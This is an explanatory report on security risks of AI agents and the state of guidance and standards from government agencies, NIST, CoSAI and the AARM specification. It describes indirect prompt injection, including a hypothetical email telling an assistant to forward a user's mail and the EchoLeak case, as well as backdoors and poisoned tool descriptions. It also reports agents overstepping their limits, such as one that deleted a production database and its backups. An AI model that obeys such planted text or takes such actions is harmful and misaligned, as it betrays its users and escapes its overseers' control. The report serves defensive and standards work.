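# The lack of industry standards for AI agent security

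## How AI agents work, how they are attacked and what a security standard does

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. While a chatbot produces text for a person to act on, an agent can send the email, change the file or make the payment itself, usually through an employee's or customer's account. CAISI, the centre for AI standards and testing within the US standards institute NIST, limited the questions in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself".

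AI agent security deals with the danger that an outsider will turn an agent against the people it works for, and the danger that the agent will do damage with no outsider involved. Someone buying a payment terminal can ask which security standard it meets and who tested it, but there is no generally accepted equivalent for AI agents.

### One task from request to result

An AI office assistant might have access to one employee's mail, files and calendar. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long written instructions, gives its test agent similar access. The agent can search, read, answer and forward email, create calendar events, read and write files, and run commands on a computer. Its standing instructions include "Do NOT ask the user for more information", which removes one chance for a person to notice something odd.

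Suppose the employee types, "Find the caterer's quote, put the tasting in my calendar and write back that we accept." The request goes first to the harness, the software that passes inputs to the model, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. The harness combines the standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the employee's request into one long text, called a prompt, and sends it to the model.

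The model cannot open a mailbox. It can only produce text, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's programming agent handles the two forms that text can take. Either the model writes a final answer, which goes to the user, or it writes a request for a tool call. Here it writes a request: search the mail for "caterer". (A tool, in this sense, is any outside function an agent can call, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service.)

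The harness now runs the search using credentials. The mailbox belongs to the employee, so the call must include proof of her permission, typically a token she granted through OAuth when she connected the account. OAuth is a family of standards that let a user give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. The mail service confirms that the token is valid, but it has no way to determine why the request was made or who originated it.

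The tool returns the text of the caterer's email. The harness appends it to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again, as it does with each new result. This step introduces untrusted text. The employee wrote the request and her employer wrote the standing instructions, but anyone with her address could have written the email. On the next rounds, the model produces tool calls for a calendar entry and then for a reply to the caterer. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the employee instead of another tool call.

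Several organisations may have been involved in that one errand. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which it runs, and warns that a well-trained model can still be attacked through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between the companies that supply tools and harnesses, the deployers who put agents to work, the users, and third parties such as the websites an agent visits. One company's protections may not cover the parts that others supply. Bolin notes that OpenAI's programming agent confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Tools that a user adds through MCP (the Model Context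 Protocol, a common way for agents to connect to tools and data) fall outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

### Prompt injection

Now suppose one of the emails the search returns contains a sentence asking any assistant that reads it to forward the employee's recent messages to an outside address. A human secretary would find this bizarre, but the model receives it in the same run of text as the employee's own request and may respond by outputting a call to the forwarding tool. The harness runs the call, and because the token is valid, the mail service sends the messages without anyone having stolen a password or broken into a server.

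This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it and the agent treats that text as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the direct form, in which the attacker types to the agent, from the indirect form, in which the attacker controls a document, web page or other outside source that the agent processes. The email is an example of the indirect form, and it resembles a real case described in the paper, a flaw named EchoLeak that came to light in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in mid-2025. An email with crafted text could make the assistant leak sensitive data without the user doing anything.

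Software has long been vulnerable to attacks in which data is treated as commands. The best known is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* presents agent hijacking as the latest version of this problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C considers the comparison dangerous. He agrees about the cause but objects that the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for language models. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it processes both the employee's request and the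 stranger's email as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all the tokens before it.

Developers label the parts of a prompt. The interface that Bolin describes gives each item a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) to show how much weight it should carry. The model has learned to respect these labels, but nothing in the way it is built forces it to. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) likewise says that language models lack a formal way to tell instructions from data.

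Training has partly helped agents resist planted instructions. *AgentDojo* is a set of simulated workplaces, one of them with an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, in which researchers plant hostile text and see whether the agent acts on it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) used ten of AgentDojo's tasks to test its original attack on recent models, with extra rules in the agents' standing instructions. The attack, a message that poses as the user and addresses the model by name, failed on every model, but other instructions planted in the same places succeeded. Ten tasks is a small sample, but this is the pattern one would expect if models had learned to recognise a particular kind of text without learning to separate instructions from data.

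David C therefore recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. He argues that ordinary confused deputies can be repaired but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a successful attack can achieve. He also passes on the rule that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the office assistant would lose its forwarding tool while reading a stranger's email. If applied strictly, the rule would also stop the assistant from accepting the caterer's quote, which was its task. This trade-off between security and usefulness accounts for much of the difficulty of writing security requirements for agents.

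### Other ways an agent can do harm

Prompt injection gets the most attention, but the office assistant could go wrong in other ways.

An attacker who tampers with a model's training can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) explains that a malicious tool supplier can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the harness then copies into the prompt. A thief who obtains the employee's token can use it without the agent, and Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a related worry, that credentials remain usable after an organisation has retired the agent that held them. Excessive permissions can turn a small error into a large loss. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*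 reports that an agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands. An agent may also overstep its task without an attacker. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in October 2026 three US agencies named the serious cases "control incidents" and separated them from actions that an adversary directs.

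The PocketOS case could fit either of the last two descriptions. Whoever configured the account would see it as a failure of excessive permissions, while whoever chose the model would see it as an agent overstepping. Which of them has to fix it depends on what they had agreed to guard against, which security engineers record in a threat model.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what is protected, who the attacker is, what access and knowledge the attacker has, and what counts as a breach. Without one, the claim that an agent is secure has no definite meaning. The table lists these parts for the office assistant and the hostile email.

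| Part | What it states | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What needs protecting | The employee's messages and files, and the power to write in her name |
| Attacker | Who might do harm | A stranger |
| Access | What the attacker can reach | Can send her email, cannot see the assistant's answers |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the system | Guesses that an assistant reads the mail, does not know which model or tools |
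| Goal | What the attacker wants, and so what counts as a breach | Copies of her messages at an outside address |
| Trust boundaries | Where one side must check what comes from the other | Between incoming mail and the prompt, and between the harness and each tool |

Each row could have other entries. Chu grades an attacker's knowledge from black-box (sees only inputs and outputs) to white-box (has full access to the system), and sorts attackers' goals into extracting private data, altering the agent's behaviour and disabling the agent. Chu also adds persistence, which is whether an attacker gets a single interaction or can run a campaign over many sessions, for instance by planting text in an agent's long-term memory that takes effect weeks later.

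Changing one row of the table can change the verdict on the same product. A filter that removes suspicious sentences from incoming mail may be a fair defence against the stranger in the table, but it does nothing against a dishonest supplier of the calendar tool, whose text does not arrive by mail.

### What "standard" can mean

People use the word "standard" for documents with very different force.

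A technical specification states precisely how a product or an interface behaves, often so that products from different makers can work together. Examples are MCP and A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that agents use to find and instruct other agents. A guideline recommends good practice, but readers decide how much of it to adopt, so nobody can fail it. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, requires an organisation to assign responsibility, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes. A company could fully satisfy such a standard and still run an office assistant that forwards mail to strangers, because the standard covers how the company manages its risks and does not prescribe what the assistant does with an email.

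A certification scheme sets out who may check a product or an organisation against a standard, what evidence they must see and how long the certificate lasts. A law binds people whether or not they have agreed to it, and it can make a standard compulsory. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which standards bodies write the technical requirements, national governments enforce obligations, and independent evaluators verify compliance. It adds that nobody has yet settled who is responsible for what.

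### Must, should and may

The verb in each sentence of a specification shows how binding that sentence is. The usual definitions come from *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical specifications. MUST, or SHALL, marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, provided the implementer first understands and weighs the consequences. MAY marks an optional item. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarified that the words carry these meanings only in capitals.

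An invented requirement for the office assistant might read, "The harness MUST obtain the user's approval before it sends mail outside the organisation." A product that sends such mail without asking violates the specification. If the word were SHOULD, a maker who found the approval prompts annoying could leave them out, give a reason and still claim to follow the document. If it were MAY, the maker would not need a reason. Two products can therefore conform to the same specification and offer very different protection. Bradner warned that the security effects of skipping a MUST or a SHOULD "may be very subtle" and urged authors to spell them out, since most implementers took no part in the discussions behind the text. He also told authors to use these words sparingly, where they are needed for products to work together or to limit behaviour that could cause harm, and not to impose a favourite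 method.

Makers at first interpret even a MUST for themselves. A conformance test replaces their judgement with a fixed procedure for checking whether an implementation meets a specification. To test the approval rule, a tester could give the harness a request to send a message to an outside address, withhold approval and check the outbox. If the message was sent, the product fails, and a second laboratory should reach the same result.

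The test is that simple because the rule applies to the harness, which is ordinary software. A tester would have no procedure for checking a rule that the agent MUST resist prompt injection, because such a rule does not specify which attacks to try, how often to try them, or which tools the agent should have at the time. The model can also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, as CAISI points out, so passing a test once proves little.

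There is plenty of written advice on securing AI agents, but there are few requirements that competing developers and deployers have agreed on, that a third party can test, and that bind someone through a contract, a certificate or a law. Anthropic, which sells agents and has no obvious interest in understating how well it can vouch for them, wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agent systems resist prompt injection, and that companies tested their own products by their own methods without independent verification. The question is why so few requirements meet all three conditions.

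## What published guidance asks of organisations that run agents

Between July 2025 and October 2026, the cyber agencies of five countries, NIST, the government of Singapore, an industry coalition and a seller of compliance software published instructions for securing AI agents. Much of this advice overlaps, so a company that runs an office assistant like the one in the previous section could follow most of it at once, but it would find it harder to show others that it had done so.

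### Advice from governments

The guidance backed by the most governments is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two US agencies, CISA (civilian cybersecurity) and the NSA (signals intelligence), and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May 2026. The agencies address government bodies, critical infrastructure and industry, and state at the start of each main group of practices whether it concerns developers, vendors or operators most.

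The agencies sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, uses the agent's wide permissions to change contracts and approve payments, and leaves logs that look legitimate because a trusted agent made every request. Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only at start-up. Behaviour risks arise when an agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted, for example by disabling security updates to keep a system running without interruption. Structural risks arise because a fault can spread through the connections between agents and tools. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can work out which of them caused a mistake.

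To address these risks, the agencies list more than a hundred practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Some are precise enough to check, such as using mutual transport layer security, in which each side proves its identity with a certificate, for all calls between agents. Others, such as "robust input validation" or building AI literacy among staff, are too vague to check. Nearly all the practices appear under the same heading of recommended best practices, without the terms MUST, SHOULD and MAY used in technical specifications, so readers can't easily tell which ones the agencies consider essential. The agencies also state that the material is general and that they accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

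The firmest advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. An assistant that can read an employee's whole mailbox would probably meet neither condition. One reason for this caution is the "immaturity of relevant standards", which the agencies say makes the other risks worse.

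Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body. The country's digital minister launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the framework has four parts, the first on how to assess and bound risks, and that version 1.5 added company case studies and advice on systems of several agents and on agents bought from third parties.

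According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026), the framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them ready-made. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, so a company may have to answer for the damage if its agent deletes a customer's records.

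### Principles for the people who build agents

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) reports more than 45 partner organisations, with Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia among the leading sponsors. CoSAI's members therefore include both companies that build agents and companies that sell protection for them. On 16 July 2025, CoSAI announced its *Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems* for agent developers, adopters and security engineers. It aimed to let agents work quickly and independently without accepting unlimited risk.

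A longer paper, CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), deals with MCP, the protocol through which many agents reach their tools. Molloy and Wampler (2025) reported in September 2025 that CoSAI's governing board had approved it, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) announced its release as a white paper on 27 January 2026. The paper covers threat modelling, the supply of tools, identity and safe deployment, and recommends changes to the protocol itself. It leaves out misinformation and general model safety. According to CoSAI's *Securing the AI Agent Revolution*, it covers nearly 40 threats in 12 categories.

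A security team could usefully write down what it does about each of the 12 threat categories. But the list doesn't specify how well a product must withstand each threat, so two teams could complete the exercise with very different levels of protection. In March 2026, CoSAI added a paper on a narrower subject, *Agentic Identity and Access Management*.

NIST also started from identity. *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, appeared on NIST's cybersecurity blog on 27 August 2026. It describes bad habits that security staff have fought for decades and that agents are bringing back, including shared passwords, access keys that never expire and permissions far wider than the task requires. On 27 October, Harold Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE published the ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).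 Both posts are part of an ongoing NIST project on agent identity.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises the tenets. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should be involved when the stakes are higher. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it cannot alter. The tenets are meant to work together. To stop a confused deputy, for example, NIST wants clear delegation, minimal access, a policy the agent does not control, and deterministic access decisions, so that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer.

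NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It also expects organisations to apply the tenets according to the risk of their own transactions, data and tools. An auditor checking a company against the tenets would first have to decide how much of each one a company of that kind can reasonably meet today, and auditors might disagree.

### A specification that a product can fail

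*Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026), a February 2026 specification known as AARM, sets out requirements for a product and a procedure for claiming that the product meets them. Vanta, which sells compliance software, gave AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, on 30 April (Errico, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, 2026). The Alliance now runs the working group that maintains it.

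AARM describes a checkpoint between an agent and everything the agent can affect. In the office assistant's case, the harness would send each tool call to the checkpoint before running it. Errico argues that the check has to happen before the call runs because agents act at machine speed and some of their actions are irreversible, so reading a log the next morning would be too late.

Six requirements carry the word MUST. The checkpoint has to:

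- intercept every action before it happens;
- keep track of the agent's stated task and its earlier actions;
- judge each action by a policy that takes the task into account;
- be able to reach any of five decisions: allow the action, deny it, modify it, ask a person, or wait for more information;
- write a tamper-evident receipt for each action;
- tie each receipt cryptographically to one agent's identity.

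The product SHOULD also meet three further requirements: measure how far an agent drifts from its original task, export its records in a common format, and limit credentials to what each action needs. A product that meets the first six requirements can claim the AARM Core level, and one that meets all nine can claim AARM Extended.

To claim conformance, a maker has to run the product with real workloads, complete a testing protocol, collect evidence for each requirement and send it to the working group, which takes up to 14 days to report. Airia (2026), which sells a gateway for AI traffic, announced on 3 August 2026 that its product had achieved conformance. The source is the company's own press release, but unlike most claims about agent security, it refers to requirements that anyone can look up.

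The specification has some gaps and inconsistencies. Its first requirement is that no action may bypass the checkpoint, but one of the four designs Errico recognises builds the checkpoint into the software development kit used to make the agent, and he acknowledges that this design may miss actions that take another route. He also requires a conformant product to address all 11 of his threat classes, including agents with excessive permissions. However, the requirement that deals most directly with excessive permissions is only a SHOULD, so a Core product can leave it out. For the rule about judging actions against the agent's task, a tester can confirm that the product consults the task, but the specification sets no minimum accuracy for its judgements.

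### The five matters side by side

The table compares the five-country guidance, NIST's two posts and AARM on five measures that an organisation would have to decide on before deploying an agent.

| Matter | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NIST, August post and October tenets | Errico, AARM 1.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Yes, with its own keys or certificates and an entry in a trusted registry | Yes, tied to the person or system that runs the agent | MUST: every receipt identifies one agent | Agreement, except on whether records must also identify the user |
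| Lifetime of credentials | Until the job is complete; fresh proof before each privileged call | Short, temporary and revocable | No lifetime; SHOULD limit credentials to each action | Agreement on narrow access; no common time limit |
| Human approval | Before high-impact actions, such as system resets, network egress and deletion of critical records | When the stakes rise, with a warning against frequent prompts | The product MUST be able to ask; no list of actions | Agreement that people should approve some actions; conflict over how often to ask |
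| Isolation from the network | Sandboxes, segmented networks, separate domains for high-risk agents | August post: a hardened harness, possibly a sandbox, for agents on a user's own computer | Silent | Partial agreement; silence in AARM |
| Tamper-resistant logs | No write access to logs for isolated agents; a person reviews requests to delete them | October tenets: a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter | MUST: a tamper-evident receipt for every action | Agreement on the aim; different methods |

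Published guidance comes closest to consensus on identity. When an agent sends email through an employee's login, the mail service records the employee as the sender, and nobody can later separate her actions from the agent's. For this reason, NIST objects to shared credentials in any context. It adds that companies can manage the agents they run themselves, but have little control over the agents that customers bring to their websites and may be unable to tell them from human visitors. NIST also wants an agent's identity bound to a user or system. AARM falls short of this because its receipts must show which agent acted but need not show on whose behalf.

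Published guidance favours short-lived credentials for agents but doesn't settle how long they should last. NIST warns against long-lived access keys because people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds a copy can use it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want credentials to expire when the job is complete. For the caterer errand, that might mean two minutes. An agent that watches a server all year never finishes its job, so the rule sets no expiry unless somebody first divides the work into smaller jobs. Errico's optional rule is stricter for short errands, since it would tie access to a single action rather than a whole session.

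The documents also differ more over how strictly to require minimal access than over any other measure. The agencies call strict adherence to it "critical", and NIST made it part of the tenets, but it is one of the three measures that an AARM Core product can omit. A buyer therefore cannot assume from an AARM Core claim that the agent has only the access it needs.

The guidance on isolation is less precise. The agencies recommend dividing the network so that an attacker who takes over one agent cannot reach others, and keeping high-risk agents in separate domains. NIST's August post concentrates on agents that run on a user's own computer, where a sandbox can restrict what they access. Neither text specifies whether agents should have full internet access or none by default. That choice matters a great deal for prompt injection, because an attacker needs a route to get stolen data out. AARM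 has no network requirements, although one of its recognised designs sends all of an agent's traffic through a gateway.

The five-country guidance and AARM differ on how to protect logs. The agencies advise against giving an agent write access to its log, which prevents the agent from altering it, while AARM requires a tamper-evident log, which reveals alterations after the fact. If the office assistant could not write to its log but an administrator could edit it without leaving a trace, the log would satisfy the agencies' advice on write access but fail AARM. The documents also differ on what to record. AARM receipts need the action, the decision, the time, the policy context and the agent's identity. The agencies also want user prompts, memory, internal reasoning and changes of privilege, though they admit that the resulting logs can be so large and repetitive that useful signals are hard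 to find. Neither document gives a period for keeping the records.

### When a person has to approve

Human approval seems the simplest of the five measures, and all of these publications include it. The agent proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. If an injected instruction told the agent to forward an employee's mail, the employee would have to approve that first.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for human approval most often. They want it before any high-impact action and wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, including for system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (traffic leaving the organisation's network). A person should also review any request to delete logs, and an agent that is uncertain should stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer. To decide which actions are high-impact, the organisation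 should classify them by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The designers or operators must make that decision, not the agent.

Read strictly, this list covers a lot of ordinary work. An agent used as an office assistant produces network egress whenever it emails someone outside the company or opens a web page. The agencies almost certainly don't mean that an employee should approve every page, but they don't say which outgoing traffic they do mean, so a careful compliance officer might well choose the strict reading.

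In August 2026, Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST warned of consent fatigue, in which an agent asks for approval so often that its users learn to click "allow" by reflex to keep working. They compared it with a known attack on logins. Many services send a prompt to the user's phone when somebody signs in with the right password, and attackers who have stolen a password trigger repeated prompts until the tired owner approves one. Approval given by reflex does not show that anybody agreed to the action. The record still names a person, which may be worse than having no record, because it assigns responsibility to someone who never really looked at the request.

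Fisher and Galluzzo offer no measurements of people who supervise agents, so the warning rests on the comparison with logins and on general experience. The comparison is a little loose, because a flood of login prompts is itself a sign that something is wrong, while an agent's prompts come from legitimate work. A harmful request can sit among dozens of harmless ones without looking unusual, which if anything makes the supervisor's task harder than the login user's.

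CoSAI had made a similar argument a year earlier. It warned that organisations might treat human review as a sufficient safeguard, that waiting for people removes much of the speed for which companies buy agents, and that relying too heavily on reviewers produces "control fatigue" and ends in "security theater". CoSAI's sponsors include sellers of AI products who gain when agents run with fewer interruptions, but NIST, which has no such products to sell, reached much the same conclusion. Singapore's May update, according to Baker McKenzie, addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Reducing the number of prompts would not eliminate this bias, because a reviewer with plenty of time and only one prompt a day can still have it.

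AARM lets the customer decide which actions need a person's approval. The checkpoint must be able to ask a person, but Errico does not list actions for which it must do so. A product could therefore conform even if its customer's policy never sends a request to a person. If a maker uses a language model to judge whether an action fits the agent's task, that model helps determine when a person sees the action. This is in some tension with NIST, which prefers deterministic access decisions, and with the agencies, which want people to decide in advance when approval is necessary.

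Published guidance includes some ideas for reducing the number of prompts. The agencies suggest letting several agents approve moderately important actions and keeping people for the most serious ones. People would have fewer actions to review, but agents built on the same model may be misled by the same planted text, so their agreement could be less reliable than it seems. NIST points to work by AI companies on "flight plans", in which the user approves a sequence of actions at the start. In the caterer errand, the employee would approve a search of her mail, one calendar entry and one reply to the caterer. An injected instruction to forward her messages to a stranger would fall outside the plan, and the harness could refuse it without prompting her. The plan would offer less protection against an instruction to put private information into the reply itself, because she has already approved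 a reply.

Fisher and Galluzzo note that standards may not exist for any of this. They also warn about prompts that ask for information instead of approval, since an agent could use them to request a password. For now, whoever configures the agent has to balance too many prompts against too few.

### How far the agreement goes

The five-country agencies, NIST and Errico would probably all approve of an office assistant that has its own identity and narrow, short-lived access, waits for a person's approval before doing something serious, and leaves a record it cannot change without detection. Most of these principles are older than AI agents, and both NIST and the agencies present them as established security practice applied to a new kind of software.

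Published guidance differs on how much risk a deployer may take. The five-country agencies want organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks until practices and standards mature. NIST wants to speed up adoption by showing companies how to run agents safely. It discusses payments and health records as areas that need strong identity controls, but does not advise against using agents there. A hospital could therefore follow NIST's advice and still run an agent that the agencies would prefer it didn't.

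Below that level, the guidance mostly lacks thresholds. It doesn't define "low-risk", "high-impact" or "when the stakes rise" with amounts of money, numbers of records or lists of tasks. This is understandable because the guidance is for organisations of every size and sector, and a spending limit that suits a bank would be useless to a bakery. But without a threshold, a requirement can't be used to decide whether a product passes or fails.

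Two companies that install the same office assistant could both tell a customer that they follow the five-country guidance on credentials and human approval, even if their controls differ. One might require an employee to approve every message that leaves the company and let access expire after five minutes. The other might require approval only before deletions and let access last all day, because it has defined the job as a day's correspondence. The customer could not tell from the companies' statements which assistant will forward mail to a stranger without asking.

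## The official standards in preparation and what the law requires

An official standard could give companies a shared definition of what it means to limit an agent's access, and a law could require them to meet it. In late 2026, NIST was preparing a practice guide on agent identity and a set of security controls for agents, but the pages for both projects showed only preliminary material. Binding European Union laws cover some agents, but most of the relevant security duties start in December 2027 or later.

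### The US initiative on agent standards

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, cannot order private companies to secure their agents. It publishes guidance, some of which federal agencies must follow, and helps industry write standards. In February 2026, its AI centre, then called CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: people should be able to adopt agents with confidence, agents should act securely for their users, and agents should work together smoothly.

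NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three pillars as industry-led standards, community-led protocols and research. To support industry-led standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for companies to draw on. It also works with other agencies to keep the US a leader in international standards bodies. For protocols, NIST looks for barriers to agents working together, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects. The research covers ways for agents to prove their identity, and security evaluations that would inform protocol design and help consumers compare products.

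Those evaluations could eventually help the customer who cannot tell two office assistants apart. But NIST expects industry to write the standards, and it prepares material to help. It does not plan to write a compulsory standard for agents under any of the pillars. In February, the initiative's page listed three deadlines for the public but no date for a guideline. The deadlines were 9 March for comments on agent security, 20 March for joining listening sessions and 2 April for comments on agent identity.

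### The identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of secure systems from commercial products, is responsible for the work on identity. On 5 February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, an early step in which the centre describes a possible project and asks whether it should go ahead. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026) proposes applying existing identity standards to agents and demonstrating how they work in practice.

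According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST asked in its concept paper whether an agent should have one lasting identity or a new one for each task, and whether its permissions should change as its circumstances change. The proposed project focused on agents inside organisations that can see and control them. Its examples were assistants for office work, agents that analyse security data, and agents that help write and release software.

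The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes a conference session on the feedback. NIST used the responses in its August post on bad identity habits and in its ten tenets in October. The tenets also broadened the scope to cover consumer agents as well as those that companies run.

Biometric Update reports that the centre will test the tenets in enterprise and consumer demonstrations and then publish a practice guide in its SP 1800 series. These guides contain example designs, build details and lessons from the laboratory. They show one way to do the job and do not set a minimum, so a company could copy the design for its own office assistant or use a different one without violating the guide.

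The project was still at an early stage in November 2026. NCCoE's page for it, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre had published a summary of the responses and replaced its fixed comment period with rolling feedback on whatever it released. On the page, it still called the project "potential" and asked whether a demonstration would be the best output, although Biometric Update had reported that the demonstrations and the guide were planned. The page was probably out of date, but a buyer would have been unwise to expect the guide soon.

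### How a control overlay works

NIST's other project builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal agencies must use for their own systems. A control is a measure such as limiting access, keeping logs or scanning for weaknesses. The catalogue has to suit systems as different as a payroll database and a weather satellite, so it states many controls in general terms. Some contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters, for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan.

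An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST (2026) explained its method in a January outline for predictive AI, which includes systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. NIST matches its published list of attacks on AI to controls that would counter them. It also identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming the organisation has adopted the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems, whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. It then tailors the selected controls to the use by recommending values for the blanks, changing the wording of a requirement or adding an explanation.

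The outline's worked example is AC-6, the control on least privilege, which limits access to what a task requires. In its added explanation, NIST tells organisations to work out the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines" (a pipeline is a chain of automated processing steps). This makes clear that the control, which people might otherwise apply only to employees, also covers models.

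NIST could use the same method for the office assistant. The attack would be indirect prompt injection, and one relevant control in the catalogue is SC-7(10), which covers preventing unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. An overlay for agents might require the harness to block messages to any address the employee has not approved. It might also recommend that the assistant's access expire after a stated number of minutes. A tester could check both rules, and any two organisations that claimed to follow them would be claiming the same thing. These rules are invented, but they would provide the kind of threshold that most published guidance lacks.

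The outline gives some reason to doubt that NIST would be so specific. Its summary table contains 11 sample controls for predictive AI. NIST planned to add explanation to all 11 but to recommend a value for a blank in only one, the control on vulnerability scanning. It did not plan to change any of the requirements themselves. The list was incomplete and NIST asked for comments on the level of detail, so the agent volume could turn out differently. If it follows the samples, organisations will get a clearer account of least privilege for agents but will still decide for themselves how long an agent's access lasts.

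The method also better suits organisations that already have the risk management process and baseline controls the overlays assume. A federal agency will normally have them, while a small company that has just bought an AI office assistant probably won't. NIST was aware of this problem and asked reviewers for other ways to decide which controls an organisation already has.

### The agent volume comes last

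In January 2026, NIST planned five reports: an overview, NISTIR 8605, followed by overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The last of these, NISTIR 8605D, would cover both single agents and multi-agent systems. NIST intended to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

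Covering agents last is reasonable because they usually contain generative models, so the volume on agents can build on the one about generative AI and on what NIST learns from earlier drafts. But it also delays the volume on the systems that can do the most damage on their own, and companies are already giving agents access to mailboxes and databases.

In early December 2026, NIST's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems among its proposed use cases. It had no draft for agents or for either of the first two volumes, whose target date had passed five months earlier. The newest document was the January outline, and the latest news, from 20 October, was the project's change of name.

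### From AI to SI

The new name came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) therefore became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

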